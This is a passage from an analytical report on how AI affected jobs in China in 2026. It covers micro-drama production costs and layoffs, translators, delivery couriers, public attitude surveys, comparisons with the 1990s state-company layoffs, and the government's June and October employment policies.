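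AI gave universities another reason for these closures, but it can't be the only one, because language graduates were struggling before it could translate well. 马江博 cites a 2023 report in which 84.5% of them had found work or further study, 1.9 percentage points below the national average. Their average pay six months after graduation was 5,695 yuan a month, also below average. Language models can have had very little effect on the figures in a report from that year.

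Ma Liang, a professor of government at Peking University, warns that schools of computing and software will go the same way unless they change. He expects that because of AI, people with low or mid-level skills will be without jobs in their field, while employers will still compete for the best specialists.

### How AI makes a micro-drama

Micro-dramas are series made for mobile phones, with episodes of a minute or two. The sector directly employs about 219,000 people and supports another 428,000 jobs, according to industry association figures that Ma reports in *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*.

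In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video for about 1 yuan a second. Soon afterwards ByteDance's drama platform, Hongguo, began to withdraw guaranteed funding from many small and medium-sized live-action projects, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. Producers lost this financing just as they faced a much cheaper competitor. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate, since a platform has less reason to guarantee the cost of actors when it can get a series without them.

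AI took over most of the filming and related work, including acting, costumes, lighting, stunts and sets. McCarthy and Jiang's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene* describes how a small team in Jinan works. The team shortens a novel or script, decides how the characters and places should look, and draws up a storyboard, a plan of each shot. Workers known as "card pullers" then prompt a video model repeatedly until it produces a usable clip, and an editor joins the clips together.

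The cost of an AI drama depends largely on how many times the team has to generate each clip. At Seedance's price, a 120-minute drama costs 7,200 yuan if every clip works the first time and 36,000 yuan if every clip takes five attempts. This may help explain why reported costs vary so much. The table compares the costs of two live-action productions in Zhengzhou with figures for AI dramas from McCarthy and Jiang and from the business news outlet Yicai's *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026).

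| Production | Team | Time | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live action, 2025 | about 40 | 7–8 days of filming | about 300,000 |
| Live action, July 2026 | about 30 | 3 days of filming | about 200,000 |
| AI, Yicai | 3–5 | 5–10 days | 70,000–80,000 |
| AI, McCarthy and Jiang | 5 | about a week | about 15,000 |

Filming the 2025 drama took roughly 300 days of labour (40 people for seven or eight days). The cheapest AI drama took about 35, a saving of nearly 90% even without counting the live production's preparation and editing. By comparison, He and colleagues' main estimate implies a 32% saving in programming.

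### Jobs and pay on the sets

Zhoutu Culture, a studio in Zhengzhou, had more than 500 full-time employees at its peak in 2025 and about 200 by the summer of 2026. Its output fell from as many as 200 dramas a month to around 30. It opened an AI studio with 50 people and offered many of its directors work there at about 30% less pay. Li Jun, one of those directors, refused because she thought live action needed a director more. Of the ten or so directors around her who had the same choice, eight accepted.

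Chan and Fu, citing Chinese media, write that the number of live-action series fell about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. 闪电新闻's *一季度AI短剧占比超95%* (2026) gives the same percentage for shoots started, without naming a source. The figure is more plausible for shoots, because the industry association's figures imply that producers released about 6,000 dramas made without AI in that quarter. If that was a 75% fall, they would have released about 24,000 in the first quarter of 2025, out of only about 33,000 in the whole year.

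The fall also followed a boom. In Hengdian, a town of film studios in Zhejiang province, 4,016 micro-drama crews started shooting in 2025, up 237% from 2024, according to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026). If shoots elsewhere grew as fast, a 75% fall from the 2025 level would leave them about 16% below the 2024 level. Many of the people who lost work had probably joined during the boom and had little other work to return to.

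Those who stayed earned much less. Day rates for featured extras in Hengdian fell from 600 to 300 yuan. Luo Haoyu, an actor who often worked with Li, told Sixth Tone that his monthly income had dropped from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000. Some businesses offered actors between 100 and 1,500 yuan for permanent rights to use their faces, at most five days' pay at a featured extra's new day rate.

AI created jobs too, but they weren't secure. One director hired storyboard artists, card pullers and editors, many without formal film training, according to Sixth Tone. Low barriers to entry also made these workers easy to replace. Xia Xue (a pseudonym) had already moved into AI video editing when her company switched from live action. She told Caixin Global that the company laid her off anyway and hired cheaper, less experienced people. The head of the Jinan team said clients paid 1,000 yuan a minute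 when the team started, around April, and as little as 150 by the summer. At that rate, a 120-minute drama brings in 18,000 yuan, barely more than the lowest production cost in the table.

The evidence on writers is thinner. Wang Zhicheng, 32, wrote scripts for children's educational animations, not micro-dramas. He resigned after the parent company laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters, and now makes picture books. He had often used AI for ideas and fact-checking, but found its scripts repetitive and uneven in how much they taught. Chan and Fu don't report the company's reason for the layoffs, so AI may not have caused them.

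### Too many dramas

Producers released nearly 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, about 17 times as many as in all of 2025. The broadcasting regulator said that AI dramas made up more than 94% of them. Xu (2026) shows in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* that this doesn't match the industry association's figures, in which AI's share fell from 95% in the first quarter to 64% in the second. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comics differently.

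AI dramas drew a small share of viewing relative to the number released. A commentary that Xu cites puts their share of "core plays" at about 4% in the first quarter, but doesn't define the term. *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that an executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 dramas released by September, or 0.5%.

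A producer can make money with a low success rate if each drama is cheap enough. At a success rate of 0.5%, an AI producer needs to make 200 dramas on average to get one hit, which costs 3 million yuan at 15,000 yuan per drama, or 15 million at 75,000. A live-action studio that spends 200,000 yuan per drama would need a success rate of 6.7% to match the lower cost per hit, but only 1.3% to match the higher one. Live action could therefore survive if AI producers have to spend more on quality, or if audiences strongly prefer real actors.

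In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) writes that AI micro-dramas face an audience backlash and oversupply. But some of the people whose work they replaced enjoy them. A background actor in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that he preferred AI-generated comic dramas to live action. In *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a 26-year-old actress called Oksana said she was "obsessed" with AI dramas.

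Money for live action began to return in the spring. By May ByteDance had pledged 1.5 billion yuan for it, six large platforms had announced at least 6 billion yuan of planned investment, and regulators had allocated funds for better productions in 11 provinces. *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* (陈, 2026) reports that rules in force since 1 September require a visible label on every episode made with AI. By mid-September platforms had removed 68,000 dramas that broke content rules.

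In November an official from the regulator summed up its policy as supporting live-action dramas and regulating AI ones. Xinhua's *广电总局重申* (2026) reports that live-action dramas would get help with funding, recommendation algorithms and awards, and that platforms must have a person review every drama before release. Review would create only a little work. If about 1,800 new dramas come out each day and each runs 100 minutes, 375 people working eight-hour days could watch them all once.

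Live-action work recovered only partially. China News Service's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) describes a clear improvement in the second quarter, partly because producers had resumed shelved projects. Junlin, an actress in Hengdian, worked only seven days in June, compared with about 25 a month in the spring. Oksana was still struggling to find roles in late November.

The remaining live-action work was often on stories that AI did not make cheaper to produce. Zhoutu's founder said AI was good at "two immortals arguing in the sky", while a family quarrel outside a village house could cost less than 50,000 yuan to film with real actors. Other producers combined live action with AI. A company in Hangzhou filmed its actors for five or six days and spent another 15 to 30 days on AI effects, which cut the cost of effects and locations by nearly 60%.

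### Delivery

Most of the evidence about delivery robots concerns their possible effects. Chan and Fu write that these robots are gaining ground across China and could threaten millions of food couriers, but they don't say how many robots are in use or give an example of a courier who lost work to one. Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, warns that robotaxis and delivery drones threaten the country's 200 million gig workers, but this total includes many people who don't make deliveries.

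Robots already carry room service in hotels and food in restaurants, where floors are flat and routes hardly change. Humanoid robots sort parcels in postal centres, though still on a small scale. A courier's route is less predictable. jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* describes riders who seem to know every shopping centre and office park and race up stairs and down alleys with noodles and milk tea. A wheeled vehicle could cover the road from a restaurant to an apartment block, but someone would still have to take the meal upstairs, or the customer would have to come down.

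Low pay also protects couriers from automation. The same article puts their earnings at around $14 (roughly 95 yuan) a day, without giving a source. Full-time couriers in large cities may well earn more. At that rate, a courier who worked every day would earn about 35,000 yuan a year. To save money, a robot that made half as many deliveries would have to cost less than 17,500 yuan a year, including repairs and supervision. Stephen G. mentions a Chinese clothing manufacturer who left automated equipment idle because starting it up cost too much.

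Officials can hold back delivery robots, as they did with robotaxis, and they have stepped in to protect couriers before. In 2021, after a magazine investigation angered the public, regulators told platforms to relax delivery deadlines and keep couriers' earnings at or above the minimum wage.

Delivery and ride-hailing are among the few jobs that laid-off office workers can start quickly. Liu Yuzhan, a 29-year-old actor with a mortgage, began delivering food when his roles no longer covered his daily expenses. A programmer who did the same would face a much larger drop in pay. At 95 yuan a day, thirty days of deliveries would bring in 2,850 yuan, about a seventh of the average monthly wage at non-private employers in the software and IT sector in 2025.

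AI may also reduce couriers' pay before robots do, because people who lose office jobs compete with them for orders. If 100 couriers share 4,000 orders a day and 20 more people join them, the average falls from 40 orders each to 33. Farquharson reports that Chinese commentators partly attribute the growth in gig work to AI, but gives no figure for how many workers AI displaced. If robots later make a large share of deliveries, displaced office workers will lose this fallback too. Wuhan's robotaxis were so controversial because they threatened a similar fallback.

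Hu Anyan, a former courier who wrote a book about the job, told jasmi.news that his colleagues were under so much pressure to make a living that they had no time to think about AI replacing them.

### The higher risk to women

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that women are at higher risk than men of losing their jobs to AI. Chan and Fu report two reasons: women more often do work that is easier to automate, such as assembling electronics, and they are underrepresented in science and technology. Chan and Fu don't name the ILO's report or explain how the ILO measured risk. The first reason suggests that it compared the kinds of work women and men do. That comparison would show which jobs AI could affect, but not how many women had lost their jobs.

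Neither reason fits the layoffs of 2026 well. Automating an assembly line takes robots and other machinery, which spread more slowly than software. If fewer women than men work as programmers, fewer women can lose programming jobs. Their small share of technology jobs hurts them more when companies hire for new AI roles, which often go to people already in the field.

### Comparison with programming

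Programming shares some features with each of these occupations.

| Work | How people check the result | Effect of lower costs on demand | Who pays for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Tests find many faults at once, but design flaws can take months to appear | Customers may order more software | The company that runs the software, and its customers |
| Translation | Someone who reads both languages compares the texts | People translate more, but often with cheap or free tools | The client, who may not notice the mistake |
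| Micro-dramas | Viewers decide within minutes | Many more dramas, slightly more revenue | The producer, who loses the cost of one drama |
| Delivery | The customer sees whether the order arrives | Cheaper delivery could bring more orders | The customer if a meal is lost, and possibly passers-by in an accident |

Micro-drama jobs disappeared so quickly partly because mistakes cost producers little money. A producer can release 199 failures and still profit from one hit. A start-up can likewise test ten apps and drop nine, but a bank can't experiment this way with its payment system. This gives programmers who maintain old, important systems another advantage over those who build new apps.

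Translation shows that jobs aren't always safe just because the work is hard to check. A client who can't read the original can't easily tell that a cheap translation is wrong, and may accept it. Translators are best placed to keep their work when an error would badly hurt the client, as in a contract. Managers who can't read code may also accept poor work from an AI agent until the software fails.

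Demand for micro-dramas didn't grow enough to save the jobs because people have limited time to watch. Output in the first nine months of 2026 was about 15 times that of all 2025, but Xinhua reports that the industry's value should exceed 120 billion yuan for the year, up from just over 100 billion in 2025. Businesses that want to automate their own work can use much more software before they reach such a limit. The large internet platforms are closer to it because they also compete for people's time, so their programmers may gain less from cheaper code.

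Learning to use AI also protected drama workers less than they might have hoped. Li Jun said she could do an AI director's job after a day or two of learning, and a job that can be learned that quickly attracts many competitors. Programmers who direct coding agents will be harder to replace as long as their work requires years of experience.

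## How programmers and the public responded in 2026

Few people in China openly opposed AI in 2026, although many expected it to make their skills less valuable. He Shujing, the Plenum analyst, told Chan and Fu that anti-AI sentiment appeared to be far lower in China than elsewhere, and that most people were positive, neutral or mildly interested. She also noticed that people who feared for their jobs, or had already left them, were often eager to try businesses built on AI. A person can feel both fear and interest, but most surveys measure only one.

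### What the surveys measured

In September 2025 Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. Nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and the younger respondents were, the more "occupational anxiety" they reported, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. The figure doesn't measure fear of dismissal, because someone who expects to keep their job but earn less could also have this worry.

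*青年关注十大话题（2025）* (2025) reports a survey by 人民论坛, a magazine that belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In April 2025 the magazine collected 4,273 valid questionnaires from students and young workers, who could pick the ten topics they followed most from a list of 20. "High-quality employment and the impact of AI technology" came second, chosen by 71.59%, after housing and living costs, chosen by 81.53%. ChinaTalk attributes the 71.59% figure to the People's Daily and treats it as the share of young people worried about good jobs and AI.

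If everyone picked ten topics at random, each topic would get 50%, so 71.59% shows above-average interest but not near-universal alarm. People worried only about the weak job market would also have picked this topic. The percentages don't quite fit the sample of 4,273, because no whole number of people out of that total gives the 62.50% published for one topic. All ten published shares do fit a group of 704. The editors may have weighted the answers or counted only some of them.

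The social app Soul asked young people whether AI made them anxious. 环球网's *Z世代AI使用报告* (2025) reports that 13.5% were often anxious and 23.2% sometimes were. Of those who were anxious, 28.6% feared for their jobs, while larger shares worried about misinformation and privacy.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Worry that AI will devalue their professional skills (Tencent) | nearly 80% |
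| Choose jobs and AI as one of ten topics they follow (人民论坛) | 71.59% |
| Expect serious harm to their own career and a risk of replacement (人民论坛) | about 20% |
| Are anxious about AI and fear for their job (Soul) | about 10% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of this range. Many more people expected their skills to lose value than thought AI might replace them. More than 70% of the magazine's respondents thought AI would disrupt existing jobs somewhat but do more good than harm overall. All three surveys date from 2025, before the biggest improvements in coding agents, and covered internet users or young people in general, so they are weak evidence of what programmers thought a year later.

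Yicai Global reported that by July 2026 Chen Qin, a data scientist at ShanghaiTech University, thought all of society had fallen into "occupational substitution anxiety". This was his impression rather than a survey result.

International polls suggest much more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. The American magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, 88% of Chinese respondents deliberately used AI, compared with 48% of Americans.

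Asterisk argues that such questions can't separate excitement about AI from a belief that nobody can risk missing it. It also mentions that 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% were willing to accept AI and believed it would replace jobs. These figures are compatible with strong fear, because people can think AI is good for the country, or useful to them, and still expect to lose their jobs to it.

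### Optimism or career panic

One explanation for the enthusiasm is that new technology has served most Chinese people well. Sheehan suspects many ordinary people shared the officials' early confidence about AI for the same reason. Asterisk notes that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Mobile payments reached people who had never owned a bank card. National pride also plays a part, especially since the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

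Many people also have little reason to see AI as a competitor. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States. This could make a national poll more favourable to AI, but it doesn't explain why programmers and other office workers were so keen about it.

The writer Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, described the rush to install OpenClaw as closer to "grassroots career panic". The job market was weak, and Chinese media kept telling people that learning the latest AI tool would get them a well-paid job. Selena Guo, who researches technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that people feared an employer would pass them over and hire someone who knew OpenClaw.

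jasmi.news calls this attitude "techno-determinist pragmatism". People assume that AI is here to stay and that refusing to use it would only hurt their own prospects. Fei Zhaojun gave much the same reason for using it.

In March 2026, people kept installing OpenClaw even after the authorities had warned about its security, which gives this view some support. But curiosity about a heavily publicised new program could also explain the queues. Panic is a more convincing explanation for office workers whose managers ranked them by token use than for the retired people who also queued.

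### The state-company layoffs of the 1990s

Asterisk traces the fear of being left behind to the reform of state-owned companies. By 1997 the government had decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the others restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan, "reduce headcount, increase efficiency", was similar to the phrase internet companies later used for their own job cuts, "cost reduction and efficiency". Between 7 and 9 million workers lost their jobs in nearly every year from 1998 to 2000. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs by the late 1990s.

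Many of them lost far more than their wages, because their employer had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. The government opened re-employment centres that offered allowances and training, and it gave tax breaks to businesses that hired laid-off workers. The money was often too little or never arrived, and one local official embezzled subsidies meant for 556 people.

New jobs appeared but often went to other people, because the laid-off workers were mostly in their forties and fifties with industrial skills, while foreign companies wanted recent graduates or young migrants who would work for less. Programmers over 35 faced a similar problem in 2026, because growth in AI jobs didn't help them if employers preferred younger candidates.

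Other regions prospered in the same years. The economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As some people became rich, many concluded that those left behind were lazy or unskilled. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, in which people fear that missing the current opportunity means missing everything. Asterisk's examples are the rush to learn English around 2000, the rush to learn programming in the late 2010s, and the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023. Many of the programmers who lost their jobs in 2026 had joined one of the earlier rushes.

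This history helps explain why people try to adapt to AI and rarely try to stop it, but it only partly explains attitudes in 2026. A 28-year-old programmer, born in 1998, knows about the 1990s layoffs only from older relatives, books or films. People in different places also drew different lessons from the 1990s. If memories of the layoffs drive the enthusiasm for AI, that enthusiasm should be mixed with more fear in Shenyang than in Shenzhen, but national percentages can't show whether it is.

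### What individual workers do

Learning to use AI is the most common advice and usually the cheapest option. Deloitte's *德勤全球2026年Z世代与千禧一代调研报告* (2026) found that young people in mainland China were working harder on their skills and using AI to cope with pressure at work, and that their mental health had improved overall. But learning AI protects a worker less when everyone else learns it too. If a company needs only seven people on a team of ten, three will lose their jobs even if all ten become experts at using AI.

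Some people go into business alone. Wang Zhicheng, the former scriptwriter, started his own studio for his picture books. He treats AI as a tool like Microsoft Word and wants people to choose among its suggestions. About 20% of the young people in Soul's survey had made money using AI, but 环球网 doesn't report how much. An occasional sale would count, so the figure doesn't show that many people could live on such work.

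Others cut their living costs. index.vn, a Vietnamese website, describes Li Li, a 24-year-old in Anhui province whose office days fell from five a week to three after AI took over much of her writing and video editing. When her monthly pay fell from 5,000 yuan to just over 3,000, she moved to the outskirts of Hefei, the provincial capital, and began applying for more jobs. Some young people go further and "lie flat", or stop competing for a career. jasmi.news mentions young people who read tarot cards on the street in the small south-western city of Dali, but describes lying flat as a niche choice.

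A government job offers much more security. jasmi.news quotes the writer's aunt, an employee of a state-owned company, who thought AI let two people do the work of three but didn't expect her employer to lay anyone off. Some experts estimate that around 50 million people are on government-funded payrolls, according to ChinaTalk. Few laid-off programmers can get these jobs, because competition is intense and tight budgets have reduced hiring.

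Graduates were already turning to less skilled work before the layoffs of 2026. Caixin (2025) reported that applications from recent graduates for sales and service jobs had risen by more than 25% in a year, while demand for AI workers rose by about 55%. Graduates without the right skills could therefore end up in sales jobs even as AI hiring grew. Laid-off programmers can also take delivery or ride-hailing work.

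The choice is hardest for older programmers with families. IANS lists mortgages, children's education and falling property values among their worries. Suppose a 45-year-old was dismissed after 22 years at one company, like the man at Alibaba, and had a $2,400 monthly mortgage, like the unemployed woman in the same article. In a city where the average wage is 12,000 yuan a month, the cap on high earners' severance would limit N to 432,000 yuan. That would cover about 25 months of mortgage payments if the family spent it on nothing else. If the home has lost value, selling it may not repay the loan.

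Dismissed workers can also go to arbitration. At the Chinese companies where Sheehan worked, employees often had, or felt they had, almost no power, and he never heard of anyone taking a boss to court. But a friend told him that such claims were common and that workers used them successfully. Both accounts could be accurate, because people are more willing to sue after losing a job than while they still need it.

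Workers who still have jobs can try to make themselves harder to replace by not writing down everything they know. One reason they might want to is colleague.skill, a program by the Chinese developer Tianyi Zhou that promises to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful to the company after AI replaces them. ChinaTalk mentions the program among the memes and stories about replacement that spread online.

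There is little direct evidence of how often programmers withhold knowledge, since those who do have good reason to keep quiet. In a related case, Zhu, a 25-year-old administrative assistant in Guangdong, told index.vn that AI helped with 60% of his work. He hid this from his supervisor because he feared the boss would think him idle and overpaid. Such secrecy may protect an employee for a while, but it is risky where managers reward heavy AI use, and it fails if a colleague documents the same job.

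### Why workers rarely organise

China has about 300 million trade union members, all in the official All-China Federation of Trade Unions. ChinaTalk reports that company unions often act more like personnel departments than staff representatives. Workers who try to form their own union risk prison, as happened in Shenzhen in 2018. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell, told ChinaTalk that federation officials have an "impossible task", because the state tells them to represent workers but forbids them to confront management or lead a strike.

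The federation also has to support the government's policy of spreading AI. Its newspaper, Workers' Daily, ran a four-part series on protecting workers' rights, and the federation has offered AI training and an AI assistant for legal questions. These may help a programmer prepare a claim, but they don't let a team bargain over how many jobs its employer cuts.

The 996.ICU protest of 2019 showed that programmers could still organise online. Those protesters could cite a legal limit on working hours, but no law limits how much code a company can leave to AI. Quiet layoffs also make organising harder, because they affect a few people at a time and those who accept a settlement have less reason to join a dispute. Guo adds that anxiety about AI makes people compare themselves with their colleagues, which gives them little reason to act together.

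Performers have been more successful than programmers at making their complaints public. In March 2026 several well-known voice actors protested against companies that used their voices for AI without permission. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2024 that using a recognisable voice for AI speech without specific consent can violate a person's rights. Programmers have no comparable claim over their ordinary working methods, and their code usually belongs to their employer.

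Censorship makes discontent harder to organise and measure. jasmi.news reports that the government had recently restricted online discussion of economic pessimism, and that in 2023 it temporarily stopped publishing unemployment data when the numbers rose too high. People may also avoid criticising a government priority to pollsters, so the lack of visible protest is poor evidence that workers are content.

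### How state media respond to anxiety

State media at first treated some fears with contempt. During the dispute over robotaxis, Xinhua said people who saw the cars as a terrible threat were like a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. By 2026, commentators more often acknowledged the anxiety but told people to deal with it by taking action.

In January 2026, days after the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs, 邱超奕 (2026) wrote in the People's Daily commentary *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?* that anxiety was useless and practical work was what mattered. He argued that earlier technologies, from the steam engine to industrial robots, had created many new jobs without causing mass unemployment. He noted that China had recognised more than 70 new occupations in five years, and told workers to improve their skills.

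The argument is about total employment, so it offers limited comfort to someone who has just lost a job. The laid-off workers of Shenyang could not simply move into the new factories of the south. A count of new occupations also doesn't show how many people work in them. Another commentary from early 2026, *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), called anxiety hard to avoid but pointed to 3.5 openings for every available AI specialist. Those openings mainly help people who already have the specialist skills.

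After the OpenClaw craze, Science and Technology Daily ran an article under a headline calling for "technological anxiety" to be controllable. It asked technology companies not to exaggerate what their products could do, and online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind, Sheehan writes. State media had helped spread that message. In 2019 a leading state newspaper warned readers that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye", according to Asterisk.

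Farquharson also describes a series of People's Daily articles that presented data labelling, AI video generation and "vibe-coding" (making software by describing it to an AI program) as exciting job opportunities. But the Jinan drama team's prices for AI video collapsed within months. Vibe-coding is open to people who never trained as programmers, so a laid-off programmer who takes it up will face more competition than before.

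## The government's employment plans of June and October 2026

In January 2026, the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs, which the government published on 23 October. On 17 June, the State Council released a broader plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). Its main aims are "high-quality and full employment" and the prevention of large-scale unemployment. The State Council attributes most of the labour market's difficulties to a mismatch between people's skills and those employers want, so it relies heavily on training. Only one of the plan's 32 items is mainly about AI. In it, the State Council promotes AI Plus, start-ups built on AI and work that people and machines do together, but doesn't mention lost jobs. Two later items provide for research on AI's effect on employment and a system for handling the risks. The State Council also wants employment to stay stable in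 labour-intensive industries, and it promises support for light industry, textiles, exporters and construction.

*China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) reports that the government had set a target of more than 12 million new urban jobs for 2026. Training doesn't help much if companies have no reason to hire. Nie Riming, of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, found the June measures comprehensive but added that "employment is ultimately a growth issue" (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*).

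### The call for prudence

The State Council's General Office, which issues documents on the cabinet's behalf, wrote the October guidelines, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026). It addressed them to ministries and provincial governments, not to companies. The guidelines set 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs, adopting AI in ways that protect employment, improving skills, providing employment services, protecting workers, and monitoring risks. The first task is to carry out AI Plus "in depth", so the government still supported the technology.

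The sixth task attracted the most attention. It begins with a priority also found in AI Plus, using AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. The General Office then asks officials to be prudent about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI in labour-intensive industries, in Farquharson's translation, and to minimise harm to workers.

Officials had already discussed the risks to employment, but Farquharson thinks no body with this much authority had called so unequivocally for slower adoption. Zhang Ying (2026) writes in *人工智能就业风险审查*, a legal analysis, that the cabinet had never treated AI's impact on jobs as a separate problem to consider before companies deploy the technology.

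The government had shown caution before October. Regulators held back robotaxis in 2024, and the State Council's June plan told officials to be careful with policies that would clearly reduce employment. The October guidelines apply similar caution to the technology itself, but the General Office set no limit on how fast AI can be adopted and named no industries. A local official who also has an AI Plus adoption target to meet can decide what counts as prudent.

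### Whether the call covers software

Economists call an industry labour-intensive when it uses a lot of labour relative to equipment. By that definition, a company that supplies contract programmers could easily qualify. The General Office didn't define the term, but the June plan suggests that officials used it more narrowly. The plan puts software in the item after the one on labour-intensive industries, among the business services that should move into more specialised, higher-value work.

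The industry ministry's policy on software is stronger evidence. On 11 September, six weeks before the guidelines, the ministry published an "AI + software" plan. Yicai's *促进软件产业就业友好发展，工信部发布AI+软件实施方案* (2026) reports that the ministry wants AI coding tools to reach 20,000 of the larger software companies by 2028. That is roughly half of them, if there are still about as many as in 2021. The ministry also wants programming to move from "manual writing" to "human–machine collaboration", according to Legal Daily's *工业和信息化部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026). Zhu Min, of a research institute for the electronics and information industry, said at the launch that AI coding was mature enough to spread on a large scale.

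The call for prudence probably doesn't cover programmers, because the government asked their industry to adopt AI faster just before it asked labour-intensive industries to be careful.

The ministry promised "employment-friendly" development of software. Lü Weifeng, secretary-general of the China Software Industry Association, said that companies would get guidance on creating new kinds of jobs, that programmers would get training for higher-value work, and that the extra jobs would have to come from new products and services.

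This could work if demand grows fast enough. Software revenue reached 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025, about 13% more than the 13.7 trillion reported for 2024. At that rate, revenue would take a little over three years to grow 47%, the rise in output per person in the earlier example of coding agents. A company that adopted such tools in a single year would have too many programmers for the next two years, unless it grew faster than the industry or didn't replace people who left.

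### Advance notice and help with a new job

The General Office also encouraged companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which a company deploying AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) reports that the term had never appeared in a national policy document before. Unlike the call for prudence, this passage applies to companies in any industry, including software.

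Beijing News's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) points out that the guidelines set no length for the buffer and no rate of pay during it. The article compares two workers to show what a buffer might need to include. A Ms Guo in Guangdong checked AI translations of subtitles for micro-dramas sold abroad. When her company gave the whole job to AI, she negotiated one more month of work while she looked for another job. Yuchen answered customers' questions at JD.com for nearly ten years before becoming an AI trainer there. He now finds errors in the chatbot's answers and corrects its settings and reference material. JD.com says it has moved several thousand customer service staff into new or upgraded roles in two years.

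A programmer would benefit much more from a job like Yuchen's, which used what he already knew, than from the time Guo got. But a small company may have no other job to offer, and its workers would then depend on public employment services. The General Office told local officials to provide these services, which include career advice, training, job recommendations and, for people who meet the conditions, help with starting a business.

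A buffer could either help or hurt the employer under Chinese law. A written warning that AI will take over someone's job gives that person useful evidence for a claim of unlawful dismissal. For the programmer on 30,000 yuan a month, winning would bring 210,000 yuan more than N+1. But a company that spent three months offering training and suitable vacancies would have the evidence of proper negotiation that the employers in the Beijing and Guangzhou cases lacked. Those three months would cost the company 90,000 yuan in wages for the same programmer, and it would get some work in return.

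Zhang Ying worries that the law rewards employers for giving a reason other than AI for a dismissal. Courts also look at whether a job has disappeared, but AI often lets three people do the work of ten, so seven lose their jobs although the position still exists. Unless courts clearly credit employers for a genuine buffer, a cautious company lawyer may prefer not to mention AI.

The buffer also can't help graduates whom companies never hire. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told Beijing News that AI mostly replaces individual tasks at this stage, and that companies may adjust by freezing hiring or creating fewer new jobs. Contractors may not benefit either, because the technology company that deploys the AI may leave any help to the staffing firm.

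Jiangsu, a wealthy eastern province, had acted first. In September its government proposed exploring a buffer period and a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries, and announced a survey of AI's effect on employment. It gave no figure for the minimum share. Such a rule would be hard to apply to programming, because a person who reads and approves code written by an agent has taken part in the work, even if the company has dismissed the rest of the team.

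### Risk assessments before AI projects

The seventh task is to assess the risk that AI projects pose to employment. Officials must do this when reviewing projects that involve market access (permission to operate in a field) and could have a large impact on jobs. For other AI projects, they should assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them free to do very little. The General Office didn't list the industries concerned or define a large impact.

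Such a review could catch a robotaxi fleet, but it is likely to miss coding agents, which companies can normally buy without a permit.

One example is Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, which had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by the end of November 2025 under an earlier national policy on large investments. The developer first assesses its own project. The county's labour officials then examine the number and stability of the jobs, the pay and the protection for workers, and can bring in outside experts. For one project, they found that the developer would have to recruit AI specialists from elsewhere, so they began planning local training. They postponed another project, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because it would support too few local jobs.

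The county had real power in the second case. But neither example involved a developer whose technology would eliminate existing jobs. Such a case is harder to assess because officials depend largely on what the developer tells them.

### Training, insurance and algorithms

Local governments already run a large training campaign, and the General Office wants them to match it more closely to demand for AI skills. 环球网's *聚焦稳就业保权益* (2026) reports that the state subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025 and planned a programme in AI skills for 2026. The five-year target that accompanies the June plan is 10 million places a year, according to Zhang Ying. This is below the 2025 figure, so it doesn't amount to an expansion, though officials may have chosen a target they were sure to meet. One person can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be lower than the number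 of places.

Courses differ greatly in how much they could help a programmer. Shanghai offers a certificate for people who promote AI products. It takes 40 class hours, or one normal working week, with at most half of them online, and much of the content may be familiar to someone who has used coding agents every day. Shenzhen ties its support to vacancies. A company that wants to lead one of the city's training networks must be able to bring in at least five other companies, and the network must be able to provide at least 300 jobs. A laid-off programmer would probably gain more from a course like Shenzhen's, because employers who need staff help design it.

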